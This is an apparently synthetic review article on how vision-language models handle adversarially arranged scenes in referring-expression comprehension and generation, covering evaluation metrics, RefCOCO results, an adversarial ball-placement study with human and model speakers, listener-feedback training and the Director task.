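# Robustness of vision-language models to adversarially arranged scenes in referring expressions

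## Referring expressions, scenes and the measurement of success

A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one particular object in a scene, such as "the book on the table". A robot or photo editor that takes instructions in ordinary language must connect each such phrase to the right object. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, now choose the right object in ordinary photographs about nine times out of ten. Researchers therefore also test them on scenes arranged to make the task harder. In these scenes, objects may stand in awkward places, near-matches may surround the intended object, two parties may look from opposite sides, or the described object may be missing. The image is not distorted. Robustness here means how much of a model's success on ordinary photographs carries over to these arranged scenes.

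### One phrase in two arrangements

A desk has a laptop in the middle, a lamp at the far end and two identical blue mugs, one beside the laptop and the other beside the lamp. "The mug beside the laptop" fits only one object, so a hearer will know which mug the speaker means. If someone moves the second mug next to the laptop, on the opposite side from the first, every object is still present and fully visible, but the phrase now fits both mugs and a hearer can only guess. The speaker needs a more specific phrase, perhaps "the mug to the left of the laptop", which works only if both people look at the desk from the same side.

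The target is the object the speaker means. A distractor is another object, usually of the same category, that a hearer could mistake for the target. In *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*, Yu, Poirson and colleagues (2016) give an example with three giraffes. "The spotted giraffe" describes all three, while "the giraffe with lowered head" describes only the target. They connect this to the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the hearer needs and no more.

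*How to best say it?* (2021), a paper on instructions for moving toy blocks, assigns to each object i the set SD(i) of all combinations of descriptors that apply to it. The unique descriptors of i are the members of SD(i) that belong to no other object's set, and the method keeps the simplest of these. If a scene has one blue block, "the blue block" is enough and "at the top" adds nothing, but if there are several, the short phrase is ambiguous. On the desk, "mug beside the laptop" stopped being a unique descriptor of the first mug when the second mug moved, although the first mug had not changed. Whether a phrase succeeds depends on the whole scene, so someone can make it fail by moving objects that it does not mention.

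### Comprehension, generation and two ways to answer

The person or model that produces a referring expression is the speaker, and the one that must find the target from it is the listener. Generation is the speaker's task. Comprehension is the listener's: given an image and an expression, find the object. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, trained a single network for both and stated the two tasks as probabilities. With S for the sentence, R for a region of the image and I for the image, generation looks for the sentence that maximises p(S | R, I). Comprehension looks for the region that maximises p(R | S, I), and Bayes' rule links the two:

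p(R | S, I) = p(S | R, I) p(R | I) / Σ p(S | R′, I) p(R′ | I)

The sum runs over all candidate regions R′. If every region is equally likely before the listener hears the sentence, the listener can choose the region for which the sentence is most probable. A distractor for which the sentence is almost as probable as for the target increases the sum and so lowers the target's probability, even though p(S | R, I) for the target has stayed the same.

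Mao and colleagues used this to train a better speaker. Their baseline learned to maximise p(S | R, I), which rewards any sentence that fits the target. Their full model was also penalised when it could plausibly have generated the same sentence for another region in the image. For an image with more than one cat, the baseline generated "a cat laying on a bed", while the full model generated "a cat laying on the left". The change also improved the listener, whose success rate on one test set of human-written expressions rose from 0.643 to 0.700 when the candidates were the true boxes of all objects.

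Mao and colleagues then passed the model's own sentences to its comprehension half, which identified the target in 85.1% of cases on the same test set, more often than it did with human sentences. They suggest that this was because the generated sentences were shorter and because the two halves shared parameters, so that if the speaker half called a dog a "cat", the listener half could still decode it. The second explanation matters for every later experiment with a speaker and a listener, because communicative success, the share of trials in which the listener selects the target the speaker meant, measures how well a particular pair works together. A high rate between two copies of one model does not establish that a person would have understood the phrase.

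Comprehension tests use two main answer formats. In the first, the listener chooses among marked candidates, such as numbered objects, and reference success is the share of trials in which it selects the target. In the second, the listener gives coordinates for a box around the object, and a rule determines whether the box is close enough. Some tests accept a point inside the object instead. Choosing among marked candidates removes most of the work of locating objects. Mao and colleagues measured something close to this difference when they replaced the true boxes with candidates from an automatic detector. With the same model and the same expressions, the score fell from 0.700 to 0.518, because the detector missed some objects, outlined others badly, and added regions that could be confused with the target.

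The choice of answer format still affects comparisons between current models. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked most models to draw boxes, but had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among numbered regions found by a separate segmentation program, because these two models locate objects poorly. Score differences between the two groups therefore reflect both the ability to understand the expression and the ability to locate the object.

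### Intersection over union

The usual measure of a predicted box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 33 pixels to the right of the other, share a strip 67 pixels wide and 100 high, or 6,700 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,700 = 13,300 pixels, so the IoU is 6,700/13,300, or about 0.50. One more pixel of shift lowers it to 0.49. For boxes of this size, a horizontal shift of s pixels gives an IoU of (100 − s)/(100 + s), so an IoU of 0.9 allows a shift of only 5 pixels. Small objects leave less room for error. With boxes of 30 by 30 pixels, a shift of 11 pixels brings the IoU below 0.5.

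Acc@0.5, which most published scores use, is the share of predicted boxes whose IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The threshold tolerates imprecise edges, which suits a test of whether the model has found the right object, but this is a weakness when distractors are close by. Suppose the two mugs on the desk touch and each fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels. A single box drawn around both has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with either one, so it passes even though it does not single out either mug. (It would fail in papers that require the IoU to exceed 0.5.) Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, also report the stricter Acc@0.75 and Acc@0.9 because a loose box can reach into a neighbouring distractor. However, strict thresholds count a slightly inaccurate box around the right object as a failure, just like a perfect box around the wrong one.

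### RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg have been the standard tests of comprehension for about a decade. All three use photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection that contain at least two objects of the same category. As Yu and colleagues describe, RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from an online game in which one player described a highlighted object, a second player tried to click on it, and both earned points for a correct click. RefCOCO has 142,209 expressions for 50,000 objects, and RefCOCO+ is almost the same size. RefCOCO+ bans location words, so its expressions describe appearance ("the man in the yellow polka-dotted shirt") and do not depend on where the viewer stands. For RefCOCOg, paid workers wrote descriptions outside any game, and other workers checked them by clicking. The game rewarded speed, so its expressions are shorter, averaging 3.6 words in RefCOCO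 and 3.5 in RefCOCO+, compared with 8.4 in RefCOCOg. Images in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ contain about four distractors on average, while those in RefCOCOg contain fewer than two.

*CoEvolve* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for recent models on the eight standard parts of the three datasets. The table gives a selection. In RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, the targets are people in the testA part and other objects in the testB part.

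| Model | Year | Mean Acc@0.5, eight parts | RefCOCO testA | RefCOCO+ testB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2024 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 90.5 | 94.6 | 84.2 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 2025 | 92.4 | 96.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 82.9 |
| CoEvolve (9B) | 2026 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 87.8 |

The three large Qwen models in the first rows span two generations of development, but their scores differ by less than one point, and the oldest model scores highest. Scores that stop moving while models improve elsewhere suggest that the test is near its ceiling. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* that the datasets contain inaccurate boxes, expressions that fit several objects, and expressions that do not match their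 target, so the ceiling is below 100%.

Not every recent model is so close to the ceiling. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives a mean of 84.3 for a model that uses few active parameters, and Sato and colleagues measured 79.3 on RefCOCO+ testB for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model. Models also have plenty of room to improve at stricter thresholds. CoEvolve, which first proposes boxes and then corrects their coordinates, reaches an Acc@0.9 of only 68.6 over five of the eight parts, the best result in the comparison by Sun and colleagues. According to *Chain-of-Caption* (2026), NVILA-8B scores above 80% at an IoU of 0.5 but below 5% at 0.9. Scores near the ceiling therefore show that models usually find the right object in these photographs, but not that they outline it precisely.

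### Arrangement and other kinds of stress

An adversarial arrangement is a choice of objects, positions or viewpoints intended to lower success without distorting the image. In machine learning, "adversarial" more often refers to other things, three of which are easy to confuse with arrangement.

Pixel attacks add noise to single pixels or blocks of pixels. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, object that this noise can change the target's appearance by an unpredictable amount. Image corruption imitates bad weather or bad equipment while every object stays in place. In *R2-Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues apply 32 types of disturbance across images, sound and text, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression. Edits to the expression leave the image unchanged. PEELING, the method of Chang and colleagues, shortens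 "A white bird stands behind two brown birds" to "A white bird" after checking that the shorter phrase still fits only one bird.

All three are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. A tester who degrades the picture of the desk can keep the same phrase and target, so any new error is the model's fault. Rearranging the objects can make the phrase ambiguous. Once the second mug is also beside the laptop, a listener who hears "the mug beside the laptop" can only guess between the two, however capable it is, and its errors don't show whether it sees poorly or misunderstands English. A tester who wants to test a listener fairly must therefore check that the expression still fits exactly one object in the new scene. The ambiguous scene is still suitable for testing a speaker, because the speaker can choose a better phrase.

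### Three ways to state a drop

Suppose that a system succeeds at rate p in ordinary scenes and at rate q in adversarial ones, and that guessing would succeed at rate c. The simplest measure of the damage is the difference, p − q, in percentage points. "Drop" refers to this measure unless a passage specifies another. A second measure is the share of above-chance success that the system has lost, (p − q)/(p − c). It equals 0 when the success rate is unchanged and 1 when the system does no better than guessing. The third is the ratio of failure rates, (1 − q)/(1 − p), which shows how many times as often the system fails in adversarial scenes as in ordinary ones.

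These measures can rank two systems differently. Here are two invented systems that choose among four marked objects, so that c = 0.25:

| | p | q | Difference | Share of above-chance success lost | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 20 points | 29% | 5.0 |
| System B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 15 points | 43% | 1.4 |

A suffers more when the drop is measured as a difference. B loses a larger share of its above-chance success, because it had less to begin with. A looks far worse by the ratio of failure rates, since it now fails five times as often as before. An engineer who must deal with each failure may care most about this ratio, whereas someone who wants to know how much of an ability is left will prefer the share lost.

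The ratio is also the most sensitive of the three to small changes in p when p is high. If A's ordinary success rate were 0.96 instead of 0.95, its ratio would rise from 5.0 to 6.3. A few wrong labels in the ordinary test set can therefore change the ratio considerably, because they add failures to 1 − p that no model could have avoided.

The share lost depends on c, which is easy to state only when the listener chooses among k candidates, where it is 1/k. When a model draws boxes, c may be well above the near-zero success rate of a random rectangle. Dong and colleagues replaced every expression with the words "the one" and asked two models for a box. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL-3-14B still scored between 35% and 39% on the three RefCOCO datasets. They treat this as a sign of statistical regularities that a model can pick up when its training data come from the same source as the test. Whatever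 the cause, some objects are much more likely targets than others before any description is given, whereas the formula for comprehension assumes equal probabilities for simplicity. If success falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the model loses a third of its success if c is 0, and 55% of its above-chance success if c is 0.35.

The formula also assumes that c is the same in both conditions, but adding distractors changes c. A listener that understands nothing and picks at random between two mugs succeeds half the time. With three more mugs on the desk, its success rate falls by 30 percentage points, to one in five.

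## Objects placed by a policy trained to make speaker and listener fail

A tester can move the objects in a scene without changing their number, which keeps the chance of a lucky guess constant. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, did this with three identical balls in a furnished room. They trained a neural network, the placement policy, to put the balls where one copy of GPT-4o would fail to tell another copy which ball it meant. They then tested people and other models on the resulting scenes. The results help to show whether the arrangements expose a weakness of models or are hard for everyone.

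### Three balls seen from two places

The rooms are 3D scans of 450 real interiors. In each scene a program places two virtual agents, a speaker and a listener, and three balls that both can see. The speaker's image shows the target in blue and the other two balls in red. The listener's image shows all three in red, so the speaker has to describe the target's location rather than its colour. The speaker writes one message, the listener picks a ball, and neither can ask a question. A random pick succeeds one time in three under either kind of placement.

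The agents stand in different places and may face different ways, so "the mug to the left of the laptop" can again be ambiguous, because one agent's left may be the other's right. The speaker can always see the listener, which the program draws as a human figure, and can work out what is on the listener's left. The listener can see the speaker in only 26% of scenes.

Tang and colleagues recruited 194 crowdworkers and collected 2,970 human-written descriptions for 1,485 scenes. Writing a description took a median of 33 seconds, and choosing a ball took a median of 10.5 seconds. Three people chose a ball for each description, and the majority choice counted as the listener's answer.

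This procedure favours the humans in two ways. To qualify, workers had to describe the target in 15 practice scenes, and at least 10 of their descriptions had to lead two or more of three other workers to the right ball. The majority vote also overrules a single listener's mistake, whereas each model listener answered once. If each person were right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The real advantage is smaller, because a poor description misleads all three listeners.

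### From an empty room to an adversarial scene

The program places the agents first. It sets their cameras level, at the height of a standing adult, no more than 10 units (presumably metres) apart and with overlapping fields of view. It also controls the angle between the directions the agents face.

The placement policy then chooses where the balls go. It is a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Its inputs are the speaker's image of the room without the balls, a list of empty positions, and the position and direction of each agent. It does not receive the listener's image or any of the messages. It outputs probabilities for the positions of the three balls and for which ball is the target.

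GPT-4o played both speaker and listener while Tang and colleagues trained the policy. Let B stand for the three positions, t for the target and π for the policy. Training adjusts π to maximise

E[1 − Success(B, t)], with (B, t) ~ π

Success(B, t) equals 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 if it picks another ball. The expected value is therefore the failure rate of the GPT-4o pair on the scenes the policy produces. The objective does not measure whether a person could solve the same scene. Training used 27,600 scenes, with 60 samples for each room.

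The policy's control over the target makes chance accuracy harder to define. Suppose a listener picks the nearest of three balls whenever a message confuses it. This works a third of the time if targets are random, but never if the policy learns to make the farthest ball the target. One third is the right baseline for a listener that guesses evenly, but a biased listener could do worse in adversarial scenes even if it understood language just as well.

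After the policy chooses the positions, a physics simulator drops each ball until it comes to rest on a horizontal surface, so its final position can differ from the chosen one. The program also requires that both agents can see every ball and that the balls lie at least 0.3 units apart. Without these rules, the policy could trivially raise the failure rate by hiding the target behind a sofa or crowding the balls together.

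A vision-language model does a last check to remove defective images. The paper's main text identifies this model as GPT-4o, but the appendix identifies it as GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. The model is prompted to score each image from 0 to 10, taking into account sharpness, lighting and visual artefacts, and to give 0 to any image that does not contain exactly three red spheres. Tang and colleagues wanted to discard scenes in which a ball was invisible, floated in the air or sank into the furniture, and to keep scenes that were only difficult. But the filter may have removed some difficult scenes before anyone played them, because a model may miscount where a person would not if a ball is small or partly in shadow. Removing those scenes would probably make the measured drop smaller.

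For each pair of agent positions, Tang and colleagues generated one scene with balls placed at random and one with balls placed by the policy, so both conditions started from the same rooms and viewpoints. The final collection has 27,504 scenes. The policy was trained in the same 450 rooms, so the experiment does not show whether it would work in new ones.

In the adversarial scenes, the balls are often more evenly spaced, and no simple description singles out the target. When two balls are close together and the third is apart, "the one on its own" identifies the third from any side of the room, but that description doesn't work when the balls are evenly spaced. The speaker writes only after the balls have landed, so it has a chance to find a good description if one exists.

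### Success under random and adversarial placement

Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model with openly available weights, as speakers. Both also served as listeners, alongside three more specialised systems. Ferret and Groma are built to describe and locate regions of an image. ViperGPT has GPT-4 translate the message into a short Python program and runs it on the image. Each model listener received the boxes of the three balls and had to choose one, so the scores do not depend on drawing an accurate box.

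The table gives communicative success in percent, first with random and then with adversarial placement.

| Listener | Human speaker | GPT-4o speaker | LLaVA-1.5 speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.2 → 84.9 | 67.8 → 62.0 | 55.2 → 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 → 66.0 | 61.1 → 57.2 | 50.9 → 49.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 63.3 → 63.2 | 60.4 → 57.8 | 44.7 → 42.2 |
| Ferret | 70.1 → 68.2 | 67.8 → 62.1 | 59.1 → 52.8 |
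| Groma | 64.3 → 65.7 | 66.5 → 64.8 | 61.9 → 55.4 |
| ViperGPT | 57.8 → 56.0 | 55.6 → 53.3 | 48.9 → 48.7 |

These scores come from 2024 systems, which newer ones have since replaced. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have rerun the game with newer models, although the material for a rerun is public. The *PersReFex* repository, under the account ZinengTang on Hugging Face, contains the validation scenes with both agents' images, the human messages and the balls' bounding boxes. *Communicating about Space* (2026) also gives two models different views of one room, but uses different tasks and scenes.

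Success falls in 16 of the 18 pairings, and the average change across all 18 is a drop of 2.6 points. It rises when humans describe the target to Groma and when LLaVA describes it to humans. The pairings are not independent tests, so 16 falls out of 18 is weaker evidence than it appears. For example, six kinds of listener read the same human descriptions, so a batch that happened to be poor would lower several scores together.

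The individual changes are also small compared with the sampling error. If the 1,485 scenes divide about evenly, each condition has some 740. At success rates around 60%, the difference between two independent samples of that size has a standard error of about 2.5 points. By this estimate, only five of the 18 changes exceed twice their standard error. The five include the human pair's fall, which is about three standard errors because rates near 90% vary less from sample to sample. They don't include either of the rises or the GPT-4o pair's fall, though Tang and colleagues report that the GPT-4o pair's fall is significant in a paired t-test (p < 0.05). A paired test can detect smaller differences because scenes that share a room and two viewpoints tend to be easy or hard together.

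For human pairs, the rate falls from 91.6 to 85.1 in the paper's text but from 90.2 to 84.9 in its table, probably because the two sets of figures were averaged differently. The table's two rates average 87.6, the overall human rate when every scene has equal weight. The text's two rates average about 88.4, the overall rate when every description has equal weight. The table's figures are better for comparing humans with models, which produced one description per scene.

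Most of the models' shortfall is already present when objects are placed at random. The GPT-4o pair trails the human pair by 29.1 points in random scenes and by 27.7 in adversarial ones. In random scenes, replacing only the human speaker with GPT-4o lowers the score by 22.4 points, and replacing only the human listener lowers it by 22.6. GPT-4o was thus about as far behind people in describing the target as in finding it. The policy's effect of 3.9 points is much smaller than these gaps.

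An error in the prompt may have lowered the model listeners' scores. The prompt describes an image with "several identical red spheres and a blue sphere", but the listener's image has no blue sphere. Both kinds of placement used the same prompt, so the error would affect the overall level of the scores more than the drop between placements.

### Humans and GPT-4o on three measures of damage

The most important comparison for interpreting the policy is between the GPT-4o pair, which it trained on, and the human pair, which it never encountered. Which pair is affected more depends on the measure. The table below also includes the two mixed pairs, and chance is one third.

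| Speaker and listener | Drop in points | Share of above-chance success lost | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 5.3 | 9% | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o | 3.9 | 14% | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o and human | 5.8 | 17% | 1.18 |
| Human and GPT-4o | 1.6 | 5% | 1.05 |

Adversarial placement raises failures per 1,000 scenes from 98 to 151 for the human pair and from 389 to 428 for GPT-4o. The human pair therefore has the larger absolute increase, 53 failures compared with 39. The gap is wider in relative terms, with an increase of more than half for the human pair and about a tenth for GPT-4o, because the human pair failed much less often to begin with.

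The order reverses for the share of above-chance success. A simple model of the game shows why. Suppose that in each scene the listener either understands the message and picks correctly, or understands nothing and guesses evenly among the three balls. If k is the share of scenes understood, then

success = k + (1 − k)/3, so k = (success − 1/3) / (2/3)

k falls from 85% to 77% for the human pair and from 42% to 36% for the GPT-4o pair. The GPT-4o pair loses fewer scenes, but a larger share of those it started with. The model behind k is crude, since a partly understood message can rule out one ball and leave a choice between two, but it clarifies what the second measure counts.

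Using the human figures from the paper's text changes the drop to 6.5 points, the share lost to 11% and the failure ratio to 1.77. The two pairs stay in the same order on every measure.

Some of these rankings could be due to sampling error. People lost 5.3 points and GPT-4o lost 3.9, but the standard error of the 1.4-point difference is about 3, so the experiment does not establish that people lose more points than GPT-4o, or that GPT-4o loses a larger share. On the same assumptions, only the gap between the failure ratios exceeds two standard errors. The data do support the conclusion that the scenes made human pairs fail noticeably more often.

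### Weaknesses of GPT-4o or scenes hard for everyone

The policy seems to have mainly found scenes that are hard for almost any speaker to describe, rather than weaknesses peculiar to GPT-4o. If it had mainly found such weaknesses, the GPT-4o pair, on which it trained, should lose the most points, other models fewer and people hardly any. But the human pair loses at least about as many points as the GPT-4o pair, and five of the other 17 pairings lose more. The largest falls, of 6.5 and 6.3 points, occur when LLaVA describes the target to Groma and Ferret, without GPT-4o in either pairing.

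The policy receives positions and a view of the empty room but none of GPT-4o's words, so it can most easily learn general regularities, such as the effect of spacing the balls evenly.

The results also hint that the damage arises mainly in describing the target. Success falls by 5.8 points when GPT-4o writes for human listeners, but by only 1.6 when people write for GPT-4o. Across the five model listeners, the average fall is 0.8 points with human descriptions, compared with 3.2 with GPT-4o's and 3.3 with LLaVA's. People can apparently describe an awkward arrangement to a model about as clearly as an ordinary one. Two results do not fit this pattern, since human listeners' success falls by 5.3 points with human descriptions and not at all with LLaVA's. Model listeners may already have failed to follow the subtler descriptions that adversarial scenes call for. LLaVA's success with people,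 at 55%, may have been too low for the placement to make much difference. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

A small drop for GPT-4o does not show that the model is robust, because it measures only the damage this adversary did. One policy from one training run found these scenes, and the physics simulation shifted some of its placements. A stronger search might find worse arrangements, and the worst permissible one may do much more damage.

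The objective does little to separate model weaknesses from general difficulty, because it rewards an impossible scene at least as much as a solvable one. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later addressed this problem in robotics. It searches for scenes that defeat vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The search varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. If a new arrangement makes the instruction false, a repair step changes the arrangement as little as possible to make the instruction true again. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the repair step moves the two objects until they are close together again.

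The robot then attempts each scene four times. Zhao and colleagues score the scene by the share of failed attempts, except that a scene in which all four attempts fail scores 0. If the robot's true failure rate in a scene is f, the probability of four failures is f⁴, and the expected score is

f − f⁴

This expression is largest when f is about 0.63 and falls to 0 when f is 1. The search therefore favours scenes that the robot often fails but can still solve, whereas the objective of Tang and colleagues keeps rising until the pair always fails. A similar safeguard in the ball game could use human pairs. A scene that they also fail would score 0, and only a scene that people solve and models do not would score highly. A drop in GPT-4o's performance would then be much better evidence of a weakness in the model.

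As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a learned policy for placing objects in referring-expression scenes, whether to make speaker and listener fail or for any other purpose. The closest methods search for failures at other tasks. For example, the simulation framework *LychSim* (2026) includes an adversary that uses reinforcement learning to find scenes where Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, fails.

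### Viewing angle and shared views

The policy moves only the balls. The other source of difficulty in the game is the position of the two agents, which Tang and colleagues varied separately. If the speaker faces direction ψₛ and the listener direction ψₗ, both in degrees, the angle between them is

min(|ψₛ − ψₗ|, 360° − |ψₛ − ψₗ|)

The second term handles directions on either side of north. If one agent faces 350° and another faces 10°, plain subtraction gives a difference of 340°, but they face almost the same way, and the formula gives 20°. A difference of 0° means the agents face the same direction, and 180° means they face opposite directions.

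Errors were most common between 120° and 180°, where left and right often swap and speakers frequently didn't make clear whose left they meant. References to a person caused similar confusion when the agents could see each other. A speaker might use "human" to mean the listener, but the listener would take it to mean the speaker and pick a ball on the wrong side. When the agents stood farther apart, speakers used vaguer landmarks, such as "on the left side of the wall" instead of "next to the table".

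Angle alone doesn't measure how much two people's views differ, since they can face the same way from opposite ends of a room. Tang and colleagues therefore also computed how much the two views overlap on the surface of each ball, dividing the area that both agents see by the area that at least one of them sees. If the speaker sees the front of a ball and the listener sees its back, the overlap is close to zero. Success rose with overlap under both random and adversarial placement, and the relation was significant in a logistic regression (p < 0.001). Overlap depends partly on where a ball lies between the two agents, so the policy could have lowered success partly by placing balls where the agents see them from opposite sides.

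Whether the listener could see the speaker made little difference. Human pairs succeeded in 87.5% of scenes when the speaker was visible and 86.1% when it was not, which Tang and colleagues report as a significant difference. When GPT-4o spoke to humans, the rates were 65.8% and 65.4%. The main results give an overall rate of 87.6% for human pairs, which should lie between the two human rates but does not, so differences of about a point in this experiment deserve little weight.

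### What goes wrong in a description

Tang and colleagues sorted the failures with human listeners into six types:

- Out-of-context reference: the speaker mentions something outside the listener's view.
- Perspective misalignment: the speaker describes its own view, and the description changes its meaning from the listener's side.
- Ambiguity: the description can mean different balls.
- Relative position error: the speaker gets a relation such as "to the left of" wrong.
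- Expression error: the description is simply wrong.
- Misunderstanding: the description is correct and clear, but the listener picks another ball.

The first three account for most of the errors, and LLaVA's descriptions generally led to more errors than those of the other speakers. In one failed scene, LLaVA wrote "The ball is near a lamp on a table", relying on objects that the listener could not see. Only misunderstanding is clearly the listener's fault, so this analysis supports the impression that errors with human listeners start with the description.

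The types also suggest one reason the policy's effect is modest. The policy can easily make a description ambiguous by moving the balls, but it can't control where the agents stand, which largely determines whether the listener can see a lamp and whether left and right swap.

Tang and colleagues classified how speakers referred to the target by labelling 200 descriptions by hand and then having GPT-4o label the rest from examples. They distinguished references to the other balls ("in front of the other two red balls"), to fixed objects ("in front of the kitchen entryway"), to the listener ("on your left") and to the speaker ("closest to me"). People used themselves or the listener as reference points much more often than the models did, while the models relied mostly on other objects in the scene. Speakers tended to compare the target with the other balls when their view was similar to the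 listener's, and turned to other objects and their own position as the views diverged.

The difference is striking because the prompt told the models to describe the target relative to the environment, their own view, the listener's view and the other spheres.

Tang and colleagues conclude that relying on objects makes the models less successful, noting that only 61.2% of LLaVA's references to other objects led the listener to the target. That figure is low by human standards but higher than LLaVA's average of 55.7% with human listeners, so it does not show that LLaVA would do better with another strategy. The training results are better, though indirect, evidence on this point.

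### Training a speaker on the listener's choices

Tang and colleagues next tried to improve LLaVA as a speaker. It wrote one description of the target in each of 200 scenes. For every description, three people and a LLaVA listener each chose a ball, which gave 600 human choices and 200 model choices. The training assumes that a failed message is still informative. If the speaker means ball A and writes "the ball near the chair", but the listener picks ball B, the phrase probably describes B better than A.

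The four training methods use this information to different degrees. The simplest rewards only the successful descriptions. Another treats every description as a correct one for the ball that the listener picked, whether or not the speaker meant it. Contrastive learning, when the listener picks the wrong ball, makes the description more probable for that ball and less probable for the target. Preference learning builds a similar comparison into the reward. With x for the description, t for the target and t̂ for the listener's choice, the reward after a failure is

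p(x | t̂) − p(x | t)

and after a success it is 1. The approach resembles the penalty that Mao and colleagues gave their speaker for sentences that it could also have generated for another region. Here a listener's actual mistake identifies the competing object.

The table gives success with human listeners on 195 validation scenes. Before training, LLaVA scored 59.7.

| Training method | With choices of a LLaVA listener | With choices of people |
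|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| Successful descriptions only | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Every description, for the ball chosen | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Preference learning | 66.7 | 69.2 |

Human choices helped more than the model's choices for every method, and preference learning did best with either source. These results come from only 195 scenes, so each rate has a standard error of over 3 points, but the larger test set of 1,375 scenes confirms the main result. On that set, preference learning with human choices raised success from 58.9% to 69.3%, a gain far beyond sampling error. GPT-4o scored 67.1% on the same scenes and people scored 90.6%. The trained speaker's 2.2-point lead over GPT-4o is only slightly larger than its standard error if the two rates are treated as independent, so it is safer to describe the two as on a par.

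The content of the messages changed along with their success. Their average length fell from 61.1 to 15.6 tokens (words or parts of words), close to the human average of 15.8. In the validation messages that Tang and colleagues analysed, the share of genuinely ambiguous messages fell from 43.6% to 36.0%. References to the listener's perspective rose from 3.2% to 20.6%, and references to the speaker's from 8.5% to 21.3%. The training used no human-written descriptions, so the shift towards human habits came from the listeners' choices alone. This shift fits the view that referring to the listener's or speaker's perspective helps, but several features of the messages changed together, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one.

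Tang and colleagues do not split the gain from 58.9 to 69.3 by placement, so it does not show that the speaker became resistant to adversarial scenes. Success could have risen equally in both conditions, which would leave the drop from random to adversarial scenes unchanged, or mostly in random scenes, which would enlarge it. LLaVA also had no measurable drop to reduce, since its success with human listeners in the main experiment was 55.2% in random scenes and 56.1% in adversarial ones. A test of resistance would need success rates for both conditions before and after training, preferably for a speaker such as GPT-4o, whose success falls by several points in adversarial scenes.

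Later work by one of the same researchers supports the general value of such training. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to describe objects in photographs. When they rewarded it only for a listener's correct final choice, its success with people rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, while its descriptions grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words. Rewarding success therefore does not automatically produce short messages like those of the trained LLaVA.

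Wright and Suhr also used a model that predicts where a person would look as each word arrives, and rewarded the speaker for guiding that gaze to the target. One version succeeded 80.0% of the time with 9.5 words, and another 75.5% of the time with 4.0 words. Their tests used photographs from RefCOCO and RefOI, where speaker and listener share the same image and no policy has moved the objects. These gains therefore also do not show whether training on a listener's choices reduces the drop from adversarial placement.

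## Scenes that speaker and listener see differently

Both agents could see every ball in Tang and colleagues' ball game, but two people's views differ more sharply when something hides an object from one of them. Suppose a desk holds two blue mugs, and a monitor hides one of them from the speaker. "The blue mug" is a good description from the speaker's position, but the listener sees two mugs that fit it. The listener can still find the right one by ruling out whatever the speaker cannot see. Long before anyone tested models on this, psychologists tested whether adults do it.

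### The Director task

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, seated 20 adults, one at a time, in front of a four-by-four rack of slots with objects in them. A "director" sat on the far side and told the participant which objects to move. The participants did not know that the director was an assistant following a script. Some slots had closed backs, so the participant could see objects that the director could not. To make this difference clear, each participant swapped places with the director for one practice round.

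One rack held three candles, with the smallest in a closed slot where the director could not see it. When he asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see. A listener who ignores the director's view will choose the smallest of all three. That choice is wrong only because the hidden candle is smaller than the others, which makes the arrangement adversarial. It is also fair, because the phrase fits exactly one of the candles the director can see.

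Each participant had six trials of this kind and six control trials, in which an unrelated object such as a toy monkey replaced the hidden candle. An eye tracker recorded where the participant looked between hearing the phrase and settling on an object. In a second experiment, 40 other adults put the hidden objects into the closed slots themselves, so they almost certainly knew which ones the director couldn't see.

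| | Experiment 1, test | Experiment 1, control | Experiment 2, test | Experiment 2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of looks at the hidden object | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Mean time spent looking at it | 420 ms | 178 ms | 452 ms | 106 ms |
| Reaches for it | 23% of trials | none | 20% of trials | one trial |

Looks are reported as averages per trial, so they do not show in what share of trials people looked at the hidden object. In the first experiment, participants moved the wrong object in 17% of test trials and corrected themselves in another 6%. Even the median time to settle on the right object was longer in test trials, at 2.8 seconds compared with 2.1.

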